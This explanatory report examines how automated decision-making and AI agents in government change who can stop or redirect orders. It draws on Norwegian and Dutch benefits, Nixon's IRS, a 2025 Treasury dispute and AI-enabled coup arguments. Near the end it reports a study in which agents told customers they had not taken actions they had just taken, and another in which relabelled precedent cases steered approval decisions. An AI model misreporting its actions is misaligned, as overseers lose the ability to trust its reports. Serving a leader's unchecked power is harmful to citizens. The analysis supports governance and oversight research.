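# How AI execution of government functions changes who controls them

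## From digital records to automated execution

Automated execution in government is the use of software to carry out official decisions, such as paying a benefit, issuing a permit or sending out a fine, without a member of staff acting on the case. Governments have kept records on computers for decades. For most of that time officials read the records and acted on them, but in many routine areas they no longer do. Software alone makes most of Norway's tax decisions about individuals (Weitzenboeck, 2021, *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making*). In the Netherlands in the mid-2010s, computers decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that citizens filed each year (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020, *Automated Discretion*). Governments have now also begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions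 through other software rather than only producing an answer.

The change affects who controls the state, because an order from the top has always needed people further down to carry it out. A minister who wanted to cut off a group of claimants once had to rely on hundreds of caseworkers to stop the payments. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that staff with varied moral convictions make it possible for someone to question instructions or blow the whistle.

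### Five steps, four arrangements

Most decisions that a government makes about an individual pass through five steps. At intake, the agency receives an application or registers an event, such as a car passing a speed camera. It then finds the facts from documents, from other agencies' registers or by asking. Next, it decides by applying the rules to those facts. It executes the decision by, for example, paying money, issuing a permit or sending an officer. On appeal, somebody reviews the decision because the person affected has objected.

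Four arrangements differ in which of these steps people still perform. With a digitized record, a computer system holds the information and people carry out all five steps. With decision support, software collects facts and produces a score or recommendation, while a caseworker makes the decision and starts its execution. With a fully automated decision, software makes the decision and puts it into effect with no person involved in the individual case, and people only help with applications or handle appeals. An AI agent can take over the same middle steps and much of intake, and it works out its own sequence of actions, whereas older software follows a sequence set by a programmer.

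In practice, offices mix these. Roehl (2022), in *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, distinguishes six types between minimal automation and autonomous decisions. Under the European guidance that Weitzenboeck cites, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result, so an official's name at the foot of a letter does not turn a fully automated decision into decision support.

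### One claim for housing benefit

Norway's housing allowance is a convenient example because its rules are simple and it was the country's first fully automated routine, already in use in the early 1970s. The Norwegian State Housing Bank runs the scheme with the municipalities. The amount depends on housing costs, income, household size and municipality, according to the bank's handbook for caseworkers. The Norwegian School of Economics reports that about 90,000 households receive the allowance each month. Suppose a tenant whose working hours have fallen applies for it.

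In an office with digitized records, a tenant whose working hours have been cut gives a claim form to a caseworker, who types it in, calls the employer to check the hours and calculates the payment. A superior then signs the claim, and a clerk releases the money. Any of the three can hold up the claim, for a good reason or a bad one. With decision support, software retrieves the tenant's income and proposes a monthly amount. The caseworker can still change the amount or leave the claim unprocessed, but can now complete with one click the work that three people used to share.

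Norway has gone further. The Norwegian government wrote in a bill from the 2025–2026 parliamentary session that automated processing alone produces every housing-allowance decision except those on appeals, using a calculation that involves no discretion. Municipal officials still check, approve and register applications, according to Husbanken, so an official could hold up a tenant's claim at that stage. The system then collects facts from the population register, the tax administration, the welfare agency and the property register. It also carries every positive decision over to the next payment period automatically, as Husbanken notes. It automatically closes a case after three consecutive refusals because of high income. The tenant has three weeks to appeal, according to Husbanken's *After you apply*, and an official examines the decision itself only if the tenant does so.

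An AI agent handling this allowance is a thought experiment, although some governments have used agents for other tasks. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper addressed to governments, proposes agents that would handle routine benefit claims from start to finish, flag outliers and write plain-language explanations while civil servants supervise. The tenant could then write a letter saying that their hours fell in March, that a grown son sleeps there half the week and that the lease is attached. The agent would read the letter, choose which registers to query, decide whether the son belongs to the household and instruct the payment system. A supervisor could intervene only if the case was referred to them as an exception or if they noticed it while the agent was still working on it.

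Who could stop the claim, or reverse a decision on it, at each step:

| Step | Digitized record | Decision support | Fully automated decision (Norway) | AI agent (imagined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Caseworker who takes the form | Caseworker who enters the data | Municipal official who approves and registers the application | Nobody, unless the agent refers the letter to staff |
| Finding the facts | Caseworker who gathers evidence | Caseworker who checks what the software fetched | Nobody on the case; the tenant can report errors | Nobody on the case; the tenant can correct the agent |
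| Deciding | Caseworker and the superior who signs | Caseworker who accepts or changes the proposal | Nobody | Supervisor, if the agent flags the case |
| Execution | Clerk who releases the payment | Caseworker, by withholding approval | Nobody on the case | Supervisor who watches the agent live |
| Appeal | Appeals official | Appeals official | Appeals official, after municipal staff prepare the file | Appeals official, if the government keeps one |

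### From street level to system level

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this progression through whole organizations. They began with the street-level bureaucrat, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens directly and has wide discretion over what they get. Officials at the Dutch student-grants office once worked this way. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, phoned students to ask how they were doing, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

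Computers came into that office in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print the officers' decisions. To automate each step, the office had to standardize the steps before it, because a printed template needs fixed categories, fixed categories need a standard assessment, and a standard assessment needs a set list of facts. By the early 1980s the officers did little more than press a button to accept the computer-generated decision. A 1986 statute then set out the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the officers. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A student could now reach a human decision-maker only by lodging an objection. From about 1996, as applicants increasingly entered their own data, the form processors also began to disappear, and the office moved towards a system-level bureaucracy, in which software designers, rather than caseworkers,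 determine the outcome of cases.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge ruled on the remaining cases. Under the system that began that year, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer sends out a fixed fine. A prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals, and can no longer reduce the fine on the grounds that a road sign was missing.

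The 2002 article's central claim is that discretion passed from case officers to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who choose definitions, give vague terms an exact meaning and decide which databases to connect. The student-finance software, for instance, applied one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis considered the change partly a gain, because software applies the law far more evenly than the old office did, where an officer might look out of the window for a student's car. But they worried that nobody had openly debated the change and that it was unclear to whom the designers answered. Their evidence consists of two Dutch cases, and they limited the argument to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, where laws written as if-then rules are the easiest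 to automate. They left open whether the argument also applies to teaching, nursing and policing.

Zouridis and colleagues revised the account nearly two decades later and found the discretion spread over more people and more agencies. One automated decision had begun to trigger another. When Dutch parents register a birth, the municipality's data prompt the Social Insurance Bank's computer to prepare a child-benefit application, and the decision on that benefit prompts another agency's computer to prepare an application for a means-tested supplement. Mistakes pass between agencies in the same way and are hard to undo. In the systems the researchers studied, an agency could not delete a decision it had stored as a code and later retracted, and the only technical remedy was to add a note that it was inaccurate. Even IT experts could not isolate the decision rules, because the software had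 grown by additions over many years.

The study also found that software engineers had more freedom than in 2002. The agency that collects traffic fines housed a small group of developers in a separate building and let them propose new applications. Data analysts searched records for patterns that suggest fraud or for ways to nudge citizens. Formal authority had not moved, since a minister or senior manager still had to approve each new application or link, but in practice the developers steered much of what got built.

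Zouridis and colleagues report that Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) found operational staff in system-level bureaucracies still had room for interpretation, and concluded that the technology hid this discretion rather than moving it elsewhere. If they are right, counting only the designers misses people who can still influence an outcome through the data they enter. The revised account by Zouridis and colleagues also left out artificial intelligence, except to predict that it would in turn replace the engineers and analysts.

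### What AI agents add

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hand-coded" for systems whose decision rules people wrote directly into the software. The Dutch and Norwegian benefit systems are of this kind. They can handle enormous volumes, but they need facts in fixed fields and links built in advance. In 2014 the computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child-benefit applications. Civil servants handled the others, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because a case crossed a border and the data were missing. Some interpretations of the law were also too complicated or too expensive to code. NAV, Norway's welfare agency, tells applicants that its system sometimes refuses a claim by itself and sometimes alerts a caseworker to a case that needs attention.

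AI agents are aimed at this remaining work. Ilves and colleagues point out that conventional automation stalls when the inputs are in old registries, PDF attachments and free-text case notes, or when the rule calls for judgement. They expect agents to interpret such material and work across agencies without perfect data integration. A fixed-rule system can read the tenant's income from the tax register, but it cannot read the letter about the son, or decide on its own to recheck the lease and ask the landlord about it. Caseworkers have kept a place in automated agencies partly because software could not do these things. As that technical reason weakens, keeping them becomes a deliberate choice for governments.

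Agents also change what auditors can inspect. In a hand-coded system, an auditor can at least in principle find the line of code that defines a household, whereas an agent may decide what counts as a household anew in each case. Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that oversight has to move from checking results afterwards to monitoring and interrupting the system while it runs. They also say that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. A government that hands the remaining work to agents today therefore has no good measure of the errors it is accepting.

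### Control points and the people an order needs

A control point is a place in the chain of execution where a change by one person or a small group alters many decisions. One example is the income figure used to calculate the Norwegian housing allowance. Until 2017 the system relied on the latest available tax settlement, and households whose income had risen during the year had to pay money back later. Husbanken then switched to monthly figures from the tax administration, and it reports that its repayment claims fell from 213 million kroner for 2016 to 47 million for 2017. Few tenants would complain about that change, but a switch to a worse figure would have reached every household in the scheme just as quickly, without any caseworker having to agree. Husbanken also says that increasingly autonomous teams update the allowance system almost every week.

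Removing staff from execution clearly reduces the number of people whose cooperation an order needs in a single case, as the speeding fine shows. The effect on a whole scheme is less clear, because automation brings in people the old office never needed, including developers, system managers and the staff of every agency that supplies data. Zouridis and colleagues observe that a disruption in one organization can temporarily halt the work of another. These people should therefore be counted, but they may not all know enough about an order to object to it. A caseworker who must refuse a tenant knows what the order does, while a technician who keeps an income register running may have no idea how the next agency uses it.

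Legal authority, the practical ability to change outcomes and the ability to halt the system can each lie with different people. The Norwegian allowance shows that practical ability can exist without full legal authority. The bank's computers have made decisions since the 1970s, yet Regjeringen wrote in its bill that the bank still lacked the specific legal basis that European data-protection law requires for fully automated decisions, and proposed a provision to supply it. In the Dutch agencies, the minister has the authority while the developers have much of the practical ability. A tenant who wins an appeal changes one outcome but does not halt the system, while an engineer with access to the servers might be able to stop every payment the same day without any right to do so. Halting the system also does more harm as staff leave. An agency that still employs caseworkers can switch off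 a faulty system and pay claims by hand, but one that has let them go can stop the errors only by stopping the rent payments as well.

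## How human staff limit what their superiors can do

Suppose a minister wants to stop housing payments to a group of tenants the government dislikes, and no law allows it. In an office still staffed by caseworkers, they can ask which statute permits the order and wait for a written answer. They can read the order narrowly, so that it covers only tenants whose claims were due for review anyway, or delay processing the files. They can also refuse, resign, pass the order to a journalist, or testify about it later before a court or a parliamentary committee.

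Only some of these responses depend on how many staff take part. If 5 per cent of 2,000 caseworkers refuse to stop payments, the other 1,900 still stop most of them, and a manager can reassign the remaining files. A refusal has much more effect when it comes from someone at a control point, such as the official who releases every payment. One person of any rank can leak an order or testify about it if they understand it. Internal warnings are weaker, as staff found with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaged income data to claim welfare debts.

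### Why replacing staff might concentrate control

Several writers argue that AI would remove these checks. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. An order has no effect until somebody executes it.
2. People who execute orders sometimes refuse them or expose them.
3. AI systems that take over the work may do neither.
4. A leader who replaces staff with such systems therefore needs fewer people to cooperate.

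In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed case that replacing human staff with AI could remove a limit on leaders' power. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and they regard people's reluctance to follow illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. They expect scrutiny to push governments towards AI systems that follow the law rather than simply obey leaders. But leaders have authority over their institutions and a motive to demand loyalty, it is hard to specify what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law, and a war or other emergency would weaken the scrutiny. In one of their scenarios, a popular president installs AI systems across the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the deployment goes ahead.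 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry especially about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

Their argument assumes that governments and armies have widely deployed AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence. In *AI and Civil Service Purges*, a February 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders assume only AI agents good enough to replace civil servants in large numbers. They write that a new president's orders often change nothing until public servants change what they do, and that the number and continuity of those servants act as "ballast". Replacing tens of thousands of people is a huge undertaking, but changing one prompt, the text that instructs an AI system, could redirect a whole welfare programme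 to favour one group over another.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former US Justice Department lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone loses their job. He writes about the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. In practice, one person cannot supervise some 400 agencies and nearly 3 million employees, who may stall an order, misread it, quietly resist it or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which agencies would use to check every memo and recommendation. A president now has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and agencies would use the model to get a presidential opinion on the rest. Similar software could search employees' messages for dissent. He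 argues that today's tools can do this, or will be able to within a few years.

*Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025) assumes the least about AI's abilities. It argues that AI need not make good decisions, as long as it looks like a plausible substitute for long enough to get staff dismissed. That could well happen, but it supports only part of the argument. A leader who replaces caseworkers with software that does not work removes people who might refuse an order, but also loses the means of carrying it out. To control what happens to claimants, the leader needs systems that can do the job. The argument would also fail if developers built agents that reliably refused unlawful orders, which is a separate technical and political question.

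### The arithmetic of exposure

An unlawful order could be much harder to keep secret when more staff know about it. Suppose *n* people know about the order, and each independently exposes it with probability *p*. The order stays hidden only if they all keep quiet, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the probability that the order stays hidden is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5 per cent, when 2,000 people know about it, and 0.999^5, or about 99.5 per cent, when five do.

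A cut of that size is plausible for some kinds of work. Rozenshtein reports that with Project Maven, the US military's AI system for analysing video, 20 people can do what once took 2,000. With 20 people, the chance that the order stays hidden is 98 per cent. A small staff could in theory make up for its size by being braver, but five people would each need a 33 per cent chance of speaking out to make exposure as likely as it is with 2,000.

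The 0.1 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the assumption that staff act independently is more doubtful than the figure. Staff in the same office fear the same minister, read the same news and may share the same politics. Suppose that in half of all cases all staff are too frightened to speak, and that in the other half each person exposes the order with probability 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent per person, but 2,000 people keep the secret about 51 per cent of the time. The last column of the table assumes that fear silences everyone in 90 per cent of cases, and that in the other 10 per cent each person exposes the order with probability 1 per cent.

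| People who know | Independent choices | Everyone silent in half of cases | Everyone silent in nine cases out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| 200 | 81.9% | 83.5% | 91.3% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 50.9% | 90.0% |

When fear is widespread, dismissing 1,995 of 2,000 people raises the chance that the order stays secret only from 90 to 99.5 per cent, because the large workforce already gave little protection. Shared ideology has the same effect if most employees approve of the order. Ignorance instead reduces the number of people who could expose it. If 1,980 of the 2,000 handle fragments of the work and cannot tell what the order is for, only the other 20 could do so.

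Whether staff resist also depends on what they expect their colleagues to do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side. Plotters may therefore gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support. Davidson says a tenth of an army can win this way even when most of the rest prefer the existing government. Civil servants could stay silent for the same reason, although one public refusal might also show hesitant colleagues that they are not alone.

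### Nixon and the tax service

Historical records can show how often officials refuse their superiors, and the record of President Richard Nixon's dealings with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is unusually full. In 1970 a White House aide obtained an IRS report on the brother of George Wallace, the former governor of Alabama and a political rival of Nixon, and its contents soon appeared in a newspaper column. The IRS commissioner, Randolph Thrower, went to the White House and warned Nixon's senior aides H. R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman that unauthorized disclosure was a crime, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974). Later that year the White House wanted to put John Caulfield, a White House security man, in charge of an IRS enforcement branch and take the branch out of the normal chain of command. Thrower said he would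 resign if that happened, and the White House dropped the idea.

In January 1971 IRS Commissioner Randolph Thrower asked to see President Nixon about political influence on the agency. Nixon declined, and Thrower resigned. Tax Notes describes his departure as a dismissal and quotes a note from that month in which Nixon asked for his removal. Both accounts can be true, and in either case Thrower lost his job because he resisted that influence.

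Nixon wanted a new IRS commissioner who "will go after our enemies and not go after our friends". He appointed Johnnie Walters, who the attorney general had said would cooperate. On 11 September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of staff and donors from the campaign of George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent, and asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters replied that this would be disastrous for the agency and the administration. He took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and he locked it in his office safe. Two weeks later Dean telephoned to ask whether the agency could investigate 50, 60 or 70 of the people on it. Walters and Shultz again agreed to do nothing.

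Walters gave the list to a congressional committee in July 1973. The committee's staff found no evidence that the IRS had screened anyone's returns because of White House pressure. Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* put the number of names at 575 and reported that Walters had never complained to the Justice Department, although the request apparently broke the law. Walters had blocked the order without exposing it, and voters knew nothing about the list when they re-elected Nixon in November 1972.

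Other officials at the same agency complied. Time's *More Evidence* reports that Dean, Caulfield and others repeatedly bypassed the reluctant commissioners by asking an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, for tax information. Caulfield testified that Acree supplied details about the evangelist Billy Graham, about John Wayne and eight other entertainers, and about a campaign worker whose donations to Jewish charities Caulfield had questioned as a possible sign of divided loyalty. When the White House wanted an audit of Robert Greene, a reporter who had written about a friend of Nixon's, Acree suggested starting it with an anonymous letter, and he later told Caulfield that this had happened. Investigators found that the IRS never audited Greene, though New York State did for reasons they thought were unrelated.

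Acree did not do everything the White House asked. Caulfield testified that when Dean ordered full audits of three or four more people, he and Acree decided not to do them. Walters was inconsistent too. In the summer of 1972, he checked on the case of Lawrence O'Brien, the Democratic Party's chairman, after Ehrlichman complained through Shultz about O'Brien's taxes. The agency interviewed O'Brien because Ehrlichman kept asking. When it then closed the investigation, Ehrlichman told Walters he had done a bad job.

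The IRS's largest programme of political targeting in those years ran under the same commissioners who resisted the White House. Senator Frank Church said in the hearings recorded in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) that the Special Service Staff, an IRS unit, collected information on about 8,000 people and 3,000 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Conservative Book Club and the University of North Carolina. The unit was already filing fortnightly reports in December 1969. Donald Alexander abolished it after he succeeded Walters in May 1973.

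The IRS cases support the claim that officials sometimes refuse, but they also show that a large staff can make some abuses easier. More staff means a greater chance that someone will expose a secret, but also a greater chance that a leader will find a willing helper. Some abuses need only one. If each of 2,000 employees has a 0.1 per cent chance of agreeing to pass on tax files, the chance that at least one agrees is about 86.5 per cent. Auditing 575 people through official channels required the commissioner's consent, but Acree's help was enough to get a few returns copied.

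### The Treasury payment dispute of 2025

Half a century later, a dispute at the US Treasury concerned a payment system in which computers already did most of the execution. The Treasury's payments bureau handles over 1.2 billion transactions a year and about 90 per cent of federal disbursements, including pensions and Medicare, according to Fortune (2025). According to *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025), an agency sends in a payment file, and the bureau's software validates it and reports possible errors or fraud back to the agency. The agency then certifies the payments, and the bureau processes them as instructed. Under federal law, the Treasury issues a payment once an agency has properly certified it, as CBPP's *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* explains. The agency therefore decides who should get money, and the Treasury carries out that decision.

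On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a halt to foreign aid. Four days later, according to *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026), a timeline by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, the Treasury's chief of staff told senior officials to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, access to the payment systems so that it could freeze payments by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). David Lebryk, a career civil servant and then acting Treasury secretary, declined, writing that he did not believe the Treasury had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency". Polantz and Mattingly, in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system to shut down USAID spending*, reported that he also suggested an option he considered less legally risky. The next day Tom Krause, a software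 executive working with DOGE, pressed him again.

Lebryk left on 31 January after more than 30 years of service. KVIA reported at the time that, with him gone, Musk's associates at the Treasury had full access to the payment system. When NPR (2025) asked him that June where his ultimate loyalty lay, he said he had sworn an oath to the Constitution.

Lebryk's refusal held up the request for about a week, but the funding freeze at USAID went ahead anyway through orders to the agency and its contractors. His emails had a longer effect. An unnamed source gave them to reporters, and what might have seemed a technical argument about access became a public one about whether the Treasury could stop lawful payments. Robinson's affidavit followed in a court case in February. The dispute therefore involved a refusal, a departure, a leak and testimony.

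Even without AI, conventional software had already routed most federal spending through one bureau's system. An official near the top could therefore hold up a freeze by himself, and his departure was enough to remove the objection. A leader who faced hundreds of payment clerks would have had to win over or replace many more people.

### Replacing the people who refuse

Leaders who meet resistance often try to replace the staff. Four days after Walters received the McGovern list, Dean told Nixon that the trouble with the IRS was the number of Democrats in it, and Nixon said he wanted "no holdovers left". But he had few ways to remove them. According to Tax Notes, a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political appointments, and civil service rules protected most other employees. Haldeman added that the White House had often kept officials from earlier administrations because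 it had nobody to replace them. Walters did leave in 1973, but the wider purge never happened, and his successor told reporters that if the White House wanted a politically responsive IRS, it had appointed the wrong man.

AI could solve Haldeman's staffing problem for a future leader. Schneier and Sanders suggest that Trump's purge of the civil service might be the last time a president needs to replace people to change what the government does.

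Dismantling democratic checks now takes a lot of work. Davidson told Filan that Venezuela's leaders turned a long-standing democracy into an authoritarian state by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law to centralize power. At one point their opponents jailed the eventual head of state. Davidson also cited Hungary as a recent case of gradual decline. He argued that leaders who do this need many helpers and must offer them an ideology or a plausible justification, which limits how openly they can seize power. Soldiers who took power in Ghana eventually handed it back because too much of society would not cooperate.

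These examples show that cooperation matters and that determined leaders can often obtain it. But they concern judges, legislators and soldiers more than civil servants, and they don't show how often an ordinary benefits officer or tax inspector refuses an order. The officials who resisted in Washington were senior, had access to the press and Congress, and probably had other career options. A junior caseworker with a mortgage may be less likely to refuse, so the 0.1 per cent in the calculation could be too high for most staff.

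### Bias, bribery and obstruction

Staff who can resist bad orders can also resist good ones. Dean complained that the IRS met nearly every sensitive request with "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure". Some of Nixon's requests were illegal, but officials can use the same methods against a lawful policy that voters have just endorsed. A caseworker who dislikes a more generous housing allowance, for example, can delay claims for it. Rozenshtein says that much of federal employees' autonomy comes from the difficulty of governing millions of people and little from formal authority, so it is hard to claim that they have a democratic mandate to use it.

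Discretion also harms the public directly. A caseworker with the power to delay a permit for a good reason can also delay it until the applicant pays a bribe. The Dutch officials who gave a girl a smaller student grant because she could sew acted without orders from above. Some of the Special Service Staff's targets also did not come from the White House. Church thought that someone in the IRS or the FBI, together with outside contributors, had decided that these groups deserved special attention, and he worried that the heads of giant agencies no longer knew what was going on inside them. Schneier and Sanders concede that AI could let a new government carry out its voters' wishes quickly. Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster service and less bias, and accepts that automated enforcement might treat similar cases more equally than people do.

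He nevertheless defends friction in government, and one of his reasons applies even when every order is lawful. Legislators have set harsh penalties expecting officials to pursue serious cases and overlook trivial ones. Software that detects and punishes every breach would make those laws much harsher than the legislators intended.

The bias and bribery come mostly from discretion that caseworkers exercise unseen, on individual files. Lebryk exercised his discretion openly, declining in writing and giving his legal reason. An objection like that hinders an elected government very little if the order is lawful, because a superior can answer it by citing the statute, whereas quiet delay obstructs lawful and unlawful orders alike. A government could therefore automate much of the work on individual claims and still keep people at the control points who understand each order and can question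 it. They would need protection from dismissal for questioning orders, which neither Thrower nor Lebryk had in practice.

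## Where control sits when an AI agent executes a government function

A government that wants to keep people at an AI agent's control points has to know where those points are. An agent that handles housing benefit has several because it combines a language model, which reads documents and proposes the next action, with ordinary software, which supplies the documents and carries out the action.

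People who control the software around an AI model can change how well an agent follows rules without changing the model. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four language models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrased European law. The experiment kept each model the same and varied the software around it. One version gave the model the whole rulebook, another made it search for the relevant section, and a third had a second copy of the model check every action before it happened. One model handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly with the checker but only 82.1 per cent when it had to search, which took it from first of the four to last. Another model hardly changed. This difference between models in how much the software affected them fell just short of statistical significance. The models were also mid-sized ones that a bank can run on its own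 computers, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

### Eight layers between the law and the payment

The table describes a hypothetical agency that runs its own benefits agent and rents the language model from a vendor. Eight layers lie between the statute and the tenant's bank account. The approvals and speeds are plausible estimates, not measurements.

| Layer | What it does | Who can normally change it | Approvals | Takes effect | Cases reached | Who would notice |
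|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute and policy text | Sets who is entitled to what | Legislature; minister for policy guidance | A majority vote; several officials for guidance | Months; weeks for guidance | All | Opposition, courts, press |
| Coded rules or written instructions | Turn the law into steps for the software | Developers and policy staff | One or two | Minutes to days | All new decisions | Colleagues who check the change |
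| Model and its training | Interprets documents and proposes actions | Vendor; the agency picks the version | The vendor's own; one at the agency | At once | Every case the model reads | Testers, if they repeat old tests |
| Case data and identity records | Supply facts about the claimant | Owners of each register; staff who enter data | None for one record; one or two for a bulk change | When the agent next reads the record | One claimant, or everyone in the register | The claimant, if told which data counted |
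| Thresholds and case routing | Sort claims into pay, suspend or send to staff | Fraud or operations manager | One | Minutes, or overnight | Every claim near the cutoff | Anyone who watches the totals |
| Permissions and credentials | Fix which systems the agent can act on | System administrators | One or two | At once | Every case that needs the action | Security staff |
| Payment system | Releases the money | Payments office or treasury | Two or more | Next payment run | All payments | Claimants, within days |
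| Logs and appeals | Record actions and correct mistakes | Records managers; legislature for appeal rights | One for log settings; a vote for appeal rights | At once; months for appeal rights | Every later check | Auditors and lawyers, often much later |

A tenant's housing benefit can stop because the legislature changes who qualifies or because a manager changes the fraud cutoff. The legislature needs a majority, usually takes months and acts in public, while a manager may be able to change the cutoff in minutes.

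Legislation can also keep people involved in carrying out a government function. In the US food-benefit programme, call-centre staff whose work involves eligibility must belong to the merit system, the protected civil service, according to *Due Process on Hold* (2026). That makes it harder to hand the work to software or a contractor. But the paper also links the requirement to high turnover and chronic understaffing, and eligible people lose their benefits when they miss an interview.

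The developers of the older Dutch and Norwegian systems defined statutory terms such as "member of the household" in code. For an AI agent, staff can write the definition as a prompt in ordinary language, and the model's training affects how the agent interprets it. The vendor controls that training, and Rystrøm and colleagues point out that an agency using a general-purpose model can no longer fully inspect or control it.

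Case data can also redirect an agent, though they seem to leave less room for steering. One way to make an agent consistent is to show it how the agency decided similar claims. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a borderline request and three closely similar past cases. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game because an update had removed an advertised feature. The customer had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play. The model refused the refund in all six attempts when the records showed that the three past customers had been refused. It granted the refund in all six when the researchers changed only those recorded decisions to approvals.

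Across three models, the same relabelling raised approvals of borderline requests by about 30 to 55 percentage points. The effect depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request being decided. In a separate run with one model, it fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases were near-copies of somebody else's request. An agency that gives its agent old decisions to follow should still guard them as strictly as the rules, because a few wrong entries could decide the next borderline request.

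An agent can't misread its permissions the way it can misread instructions. In Huyut's simulated bank, every action the model requested went through, so nothing stopped a forbidden transfer. A benefits agency can instead give only a payments officer the credentials (digital keys to another computer system) that release a payment. The agent can still prepare a payment, and may get it wrong, but it can't release the payment itself.

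Logs matter more with agents than with older software, because an agent also describes its own work. In 26 per cent of the violations Huyut recorded, the agent told the customer that it had not taken the action it had just taken. That figure comes from an exploratory analysis that used two language models as judges and a human check. Anyone who checked only the conversations would have counted these violations as correct refusals, so auditors need the list of executed actions as well as the letters to claimants.

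### One fraud cutoff and a million claims

One person can affect thousands of claimants by changing a setting in the thresholds layer. A hypothetical agency pays a million housing claims. Its software gives every claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, and the agent suspends any claim that scores 90 or more, which stops payments to 2 per cent of claimants, or 20,000 people. If a manager lowers the cutoff to 80, suspensions rise to 6 per cent, or 60,000 people. The additional 40,000 lose their payments until they can show that they are entitled to them.

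Almost nothing else in the system has changed. The statute still allows the agency to suspend a payment when it suspects fraud, and the agent still has instructions to suspend claims above the cutoff. Every claimant has the same score as the day before, calculated from the same data. The agent already had permission to suspend claims, so it needs no new approval from an administrator. The payments office receives 940,000 payments instead of 980,000. If it checks only that each payment is valid, it finds no errors, because all 940,000 payments are valid. The logs contain 60,000 entries that correctly record the score and the cutoff as the reason for the suspension.

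Tenants are probably the first people outside the fraud team to notice, followed by the appeals office. If one suspended claimant in ten appeals, the number of appeals rises from 2,000 to 6,000. An office staffed for 2,000 a month would take three months to clear them, and a tenant at the back of the queue could owe three months' rent by then.

How many of the 40,000 would be entitled to their money depends on how well the score predicts cheating. If it works at all, the newly suspended claimants are less likely to be cheating than the original 20,000, because they scored lower. When the British tax authority used travel records to stop child benefit for about 23,800 families, around 13,700 turned out to be eligible, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. At the same error rate, about 23,000 of the 40,000 would be wrongly suspended.

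Suppose the agency has no fraud software and employs 2,000 caseworkers with 500 claims each. To get the same result, the manager must write to all of them and explain what now counts as suspicious. Each caseworker would suspend about 30 claims instead of about 10, and would have to open the extra 20 files. Some would ask what had changed. If a fifth of the caseworkers kept using the old standard, 8,000 of the 40,000 tenants would still get their payments, whereas the software applies the new cutoff to everyone.

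The checks need not take caseworkers long. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports that experienced staff in one US state needed under five minutes to check the income details in a food-benefit case. At five minutes each, 40,000 checks would take about 3,300 hours, or 100 minutes for each of 2,000 caseworkers. If automation had cut the staff to 20 reviewers, each would need just over four weeks of full-time work, and the agency would be tempted to leave the suspensions in place without checking them.

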